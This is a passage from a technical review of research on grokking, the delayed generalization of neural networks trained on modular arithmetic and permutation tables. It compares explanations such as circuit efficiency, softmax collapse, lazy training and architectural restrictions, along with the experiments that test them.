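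Another experiment measured the effect of the training share on a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements (the group S₅), and performing any two in sequence is equivalent to a single rearrangement, so the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. When the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of them, removing a further 1 percent of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent makes the network take five to eight times as long.

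As the training set shrank, the time needed to fit the training equations stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall. Less data therefore delays generalization without slowing learning overall.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between a circuit that memorizes the training sums and one that computes the answer. Earlier work had shown that the computing circuit turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and adds the angles. This works because angles return to zero after a full turn, just as the sums start again from zero at 113. The computing circuit grows smoothly, long after training accuracy is perfect. Grokking is therefore a gradual reorganization that shows up late in test accuracy.

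Both circuits fit the training data, but weight decay favours the one that does so with smaller weights. The total loss is

L = L_CE + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_CE is the usual prediction loss, λ is the strength of weight decay and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, from a small weight norm.

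The memorizing circuit needs a larger norm for each added training example, whereas the computing circuit already gives the right answer for that example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which computing is more efficient than memorizing. If the dataset is larger than this, training gradually shifts weight from the memorizing circuit to the computing one; otherwise, the network continues to memorize.

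To check this, the team trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on computing the answer. The norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the networks that memorized and stayed constant in the others.

They also took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This size hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking is stronger evidence for a threshold than a failure to generalize from scratch, because a network trained from scratch might only need more time, while these networks already had the computing circuit and lost it with further training.

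Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, or 12 to 16 percent of the table. At least six improved late and ended with middling test accuracy, although the team suspects that many of these would have generalized fully with more training.

The circuit efficiency theory explains a network's final state better than it explains how long the network takes to get there. Varma and colleagues assume that the network learns the computing circuit more slowly, but they don't explain why, or why the delay grows so quickly as the dataset shrinks. They accept that their account is incomplete, since networks can grok without weight decay, as the division network of Power and colleagues did. They suggest that gradient descent may have another, similar bias towards efficient circuits.

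### When rounding errors stop learning

Without weight decay, many networks memorize a small training set and never generalize. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to rounding errors in the output softmax. This is different from the softmax inside attention, which Hoffmann and colleagues altered.

The softmax divides the exponential of the right answer's logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Standard 32-bit numbers store about 24 significant binary digits, so if the right logit exceeds another by more than about 17, the other logit's exponential is too small to change the sum. When this is true for every wrong answer, the right answer's computed probability is exactly 1. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right logit. Prieto and colleagues call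 this softmax collapse.

On somewhat larger training sets, networks began to generalize and then stopped when collapse set in. They stopped later with 64-bit numbers, which allow a difference of about 37, and earlier with 16-bit numbers. Setting the gradient for the right answers to zero by hand also stopped generalization in much the same way. These tests are good evidence that rounding, not a lack of time, prevented the jump.

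StableMax replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

The probability of an answer is its s(x) divided by the sum of s(x) over all answers. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 20 and two wrong answers have logits of 0. After rounding, softmax gives the right answer a probability of 1, so learning on that example stops. StableMax gives it 21/(21 + 1 + 1) = 0.91, which leaves a loss of 0.09 nats to reduce.

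Prieto and colleagues tested this by training a network on 40 percent of the sums modulo 113, without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. With StableMax, the network generalized, but only well after it had memorized the training sums. StableMax therefore made generalization possible in this setting but did not remove the delay.

The team attributes the delay to the network lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. Once a network answers every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 makes its answers more confident without changing them. In a simple three-layer network, raising every weight by 10 percent multiplies the logits by 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. After memorization, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the logits, and their continued growth eventually leads to collapse.

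To block the shortcut, the team removed the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)] θ.

A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without an initial memorization phase. One study therefore found separate causes for the absence of a jump in test accuracy and for its delay.

### Embeddings from a smaller network

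A different approach gives the network better input features. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) first compared several ways of representing the numbers. Networks generalized late when each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol or an embedding from an OpenAI text model. When the input contained the sines and cosines that the computing circuit uses, the networks memorized and generalized at the same time.

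Supplying these features by hand gives the network part of the solution. Xu and colleagues instead trained a small network on the same data and used its embeddings to initialize a larger one. In one experiment, the small network had three layers and no attention, and they stopped training it when its test accuracy reached 30 percent. The larger network, an eight-layer transformer, generalized with little delay.

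| | Small network | Transformer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With transferred embeddings | 2.8 seconds | 71.1 seconds | 73.9 seconds |
| From scratch | none | 392.7 seconds | 392.7 seconds |

Even with the small network's training included, the method was 5.3 times faster.

Some of the delay remains, because the small network has to start generalizing first. The team gave the larger network embeddings from eight stages of the small network's training, and the larger network did well only with those from after the small network's jump to generalization. All eight sets entered the larger network in the same way, so the benefit comes from what the embeddings contain. This is good evidence that slow learning of input features causes much of the delay, and that a small network can learn those features with little compute.

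### Large weights or fixed features

Two older explanations concern the state of the network at the start of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argue that the weights start out too large, or become too large during memorization. Networks with large weights can fit the training data in many ways, most of which do not generalize. Weight decay then has to shrink the weights to a suitable size. If nothing opposes the decay, going from norm w₀ to norm w_c takes

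t = ln(w₀/w_c)/λ.

Halving the weight decay doubles this time, while doubling the initial norm adds only 0.69/λ.

The team tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalize without delay. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network then fitted the training images quickly but generalized much later. On modular addition, they almost eliminated the delay by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value.

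Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, think that weight size matters only indirectly. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial features:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀).

Such a network can fit its training data without learning new features. It generalizes later, when training changes its features. The paper calls this rich training. Large initial weights make training lazier, and so does multiplying the network's output by a large number α, because the weights then need to move only 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount.

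Kumar and colleagues therefore changed α and kept the initial weights unchanged. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, the delay vanished at α = 0.15. Reducing α also removed the delay that large initial weights had caused on MNIST, which supports their explanation over Liu and colleagues'.

Changing α also changes the speed of learning, so the paper describes dividing the learning rate by α² to keep the initial speed constant under plain gradient descent. The transformer was trained with AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay. AdamW's steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, so a change of speed is harder to rule out for the transformer.

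The two explanations may describe different parts of the same process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast lazy phase, after which the weight norm slowly falls, leading to rich training. But lazy training is probably not the whole cause of the delay, because Xu and colleagues still saw one after carefully tuning the initial weight scale.

### Two changes to the architecture

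In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) removes the delay by placing two restrictions on what a transformer can do, both from the first training step. The network trains on 30 percent of the table.

The first restriction rescales the vectors in the residual stream to length 1 before and after each layer's update, so only their direction can carry information. It also limits the logits to between −10 and 10. Training and test accuracy then rise together on modular addition and multiplication. For addition, the limit on the logits could account for the result, since Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by controlling the growth of the logits. The multiplication result is more informative because Yildirim limited the logits in the comparison networks too.

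The second restriction makes the attention head read equally from all three tokens (the two numbers and the equals sign), which also removes the delay. Yildirim's explanation is that freely learned attention helps the network memorize particular pairs.

Extra data may be a simpler explanation. Uniform attention makes the network treat a + b and b + a alike, so training on one sum also trains the network on its reverse. If the training set contains a random 30 percent of the sums, it covers 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent of the table once reversed sums are counted. Power and colleagues found that larger training sets shorten the delay. Training an ordinary transformer on each training sum in both orders would test how much of the effect comes from the extra data.

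As a control, Yildirim applied the first restriction to S₅, where the order of the two rearrangements matters. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but none generalized before training ended. Power and colleagues showed that ordinary transformers can generalize from 30 percent of this table, so the restriction does not speed up learning on every task. Yildirim concludes that it helps only when it suits the structure of the task.

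*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) interprets the spherical result differently. It predicts that the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight norms of the memorizing and generalizing solutions, and claims that the sphere removes the difference between these norms. But the sphere fixes the length of the activations and leaves most of the weights free to grow. Confirming the theory would require measuring the weight norms of the restricted networks.

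### More than one explanation for each change

Most of these changes affect more than their intended target.

| Change | Intended target | Another possible reason for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gradient along the weights | Growth of the logits | The weight norm also grows more slowly |
| Hold the weight norm at 0.8 | Size of the weights | Training is less lazy |
| Multiply the output by 0.15 | Lazy training | The logits start smaller |
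| Transfer embeddings | Input features | The network has less left to learn |
| Fix the length of the residual stream | Information carried by vector length | The logits cannot keep growing |
| Read equally from all tokens | Learned attention | Each sum also teaches the reversed sum |

Several rows may describe the same underlying change. *Position* (2025) shows that in a simple linear model, smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger targets all reduce the ratio of weight size to target size. In that model, the three interventions are therefore different ways to make training less lazy.

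Changing the inputs can also change the delay by making memorization easier or harder. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of 113 separate inputs, training and test accuracy rose together. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) instead induced grokking by adding uninformative inputs. They also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so an explanation based only on neural-network circuits cannot cover every case.

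Each team can therefore show that its change moves the jump, but this does not make its explanation the only one.

### Evidence beyond timing

These interventions might share a mechanism, each meet a different necessary condition, or simply speed up learning. Grokking makes the last possibility fairly easy to test, because a general speed-up would make memorization and generalization happen earlier by the same factor.

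At least two of the changes fail this test. Power and colleagues found that more data shortened only the time to generalize. In a small regression task, Liu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay did not change the time to fit the training data, but the time to generalize fell in inverse proportion to the weight decay. Reporting both times is also useful because the gap between them can close when memorizing becomes slower, without the network generalizing any sooner.

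Generalization seems to require both enough data and a usable gradient, so having one would not make up for lacking the other. Changing the weight decay did not make networks generalize below the critical dataset size, and softmax collapse can stop learning even when there is enough data. These conditions determine whether a network generalizes at all, but a network that meets both can still take a long time to do so, as the StableMax runs did.

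Showing that different changes share a mechanism requires measuring the quantity they are supposed to act through. If they all work by reducing the weight norm, for example, networks should generalize at about the same norm whichever change the experimenter makes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports this pattern for addition modulo 59, where the norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30 to 65 percent. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) similarly finds that the choice of activation function changed how fast the norm fell but not the norm at which the network generalized.

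However, that level varied with weight decay in the first study, from about 49 with strong decay to 63 with weak decay. Kumar and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) all found that networks trained without weight decay can grok while their norm rises. A falling norm may therefore control the delay in the usual setup, but it cannot explain every case.

Measuring the norm is also weaker evidence than controlling it. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) does both. It adds a loss term that pulls together the network's representations of sums with the same answer. Two controls apply the same term to the wrong groups, either pairs with the same difference or random sets of the same sizes. A third control trains an ordinary network but forces its weight norm to follow the same course as in the run with the added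 loss term.

If only the correct groups shorten the delay, and copying the norm does not, the content of the representations matters. If copying the norm works equally well, the groups probably shortened the delay by changing the norm. The same control would help with most rows of the table above. For example, an experimenter could remove the component of the gradient along the weights while forcing the norm to follow its usual course, and see whether the delay returns.

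Finally, the networks' internal representations should be compared. Yildirim reports that the spherical networks still use sines and cosines, which suggests that they reach the usual solution sooner instead of finding another one. But the internal change may not happen at the same time as the jump in accuracy. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) measured how far a network's representations had compressed into fewer independent directions by the time it generalized. In an ordinary transformer, 87 percent of the compression came before the jump, compared with only 25 percent in one with LayerNorm, a common operation that rescales activations. An architectural change can therefore alter how much of the compression is complete when accuracy jumps, which cannot be determined from the timing of the jump alone.
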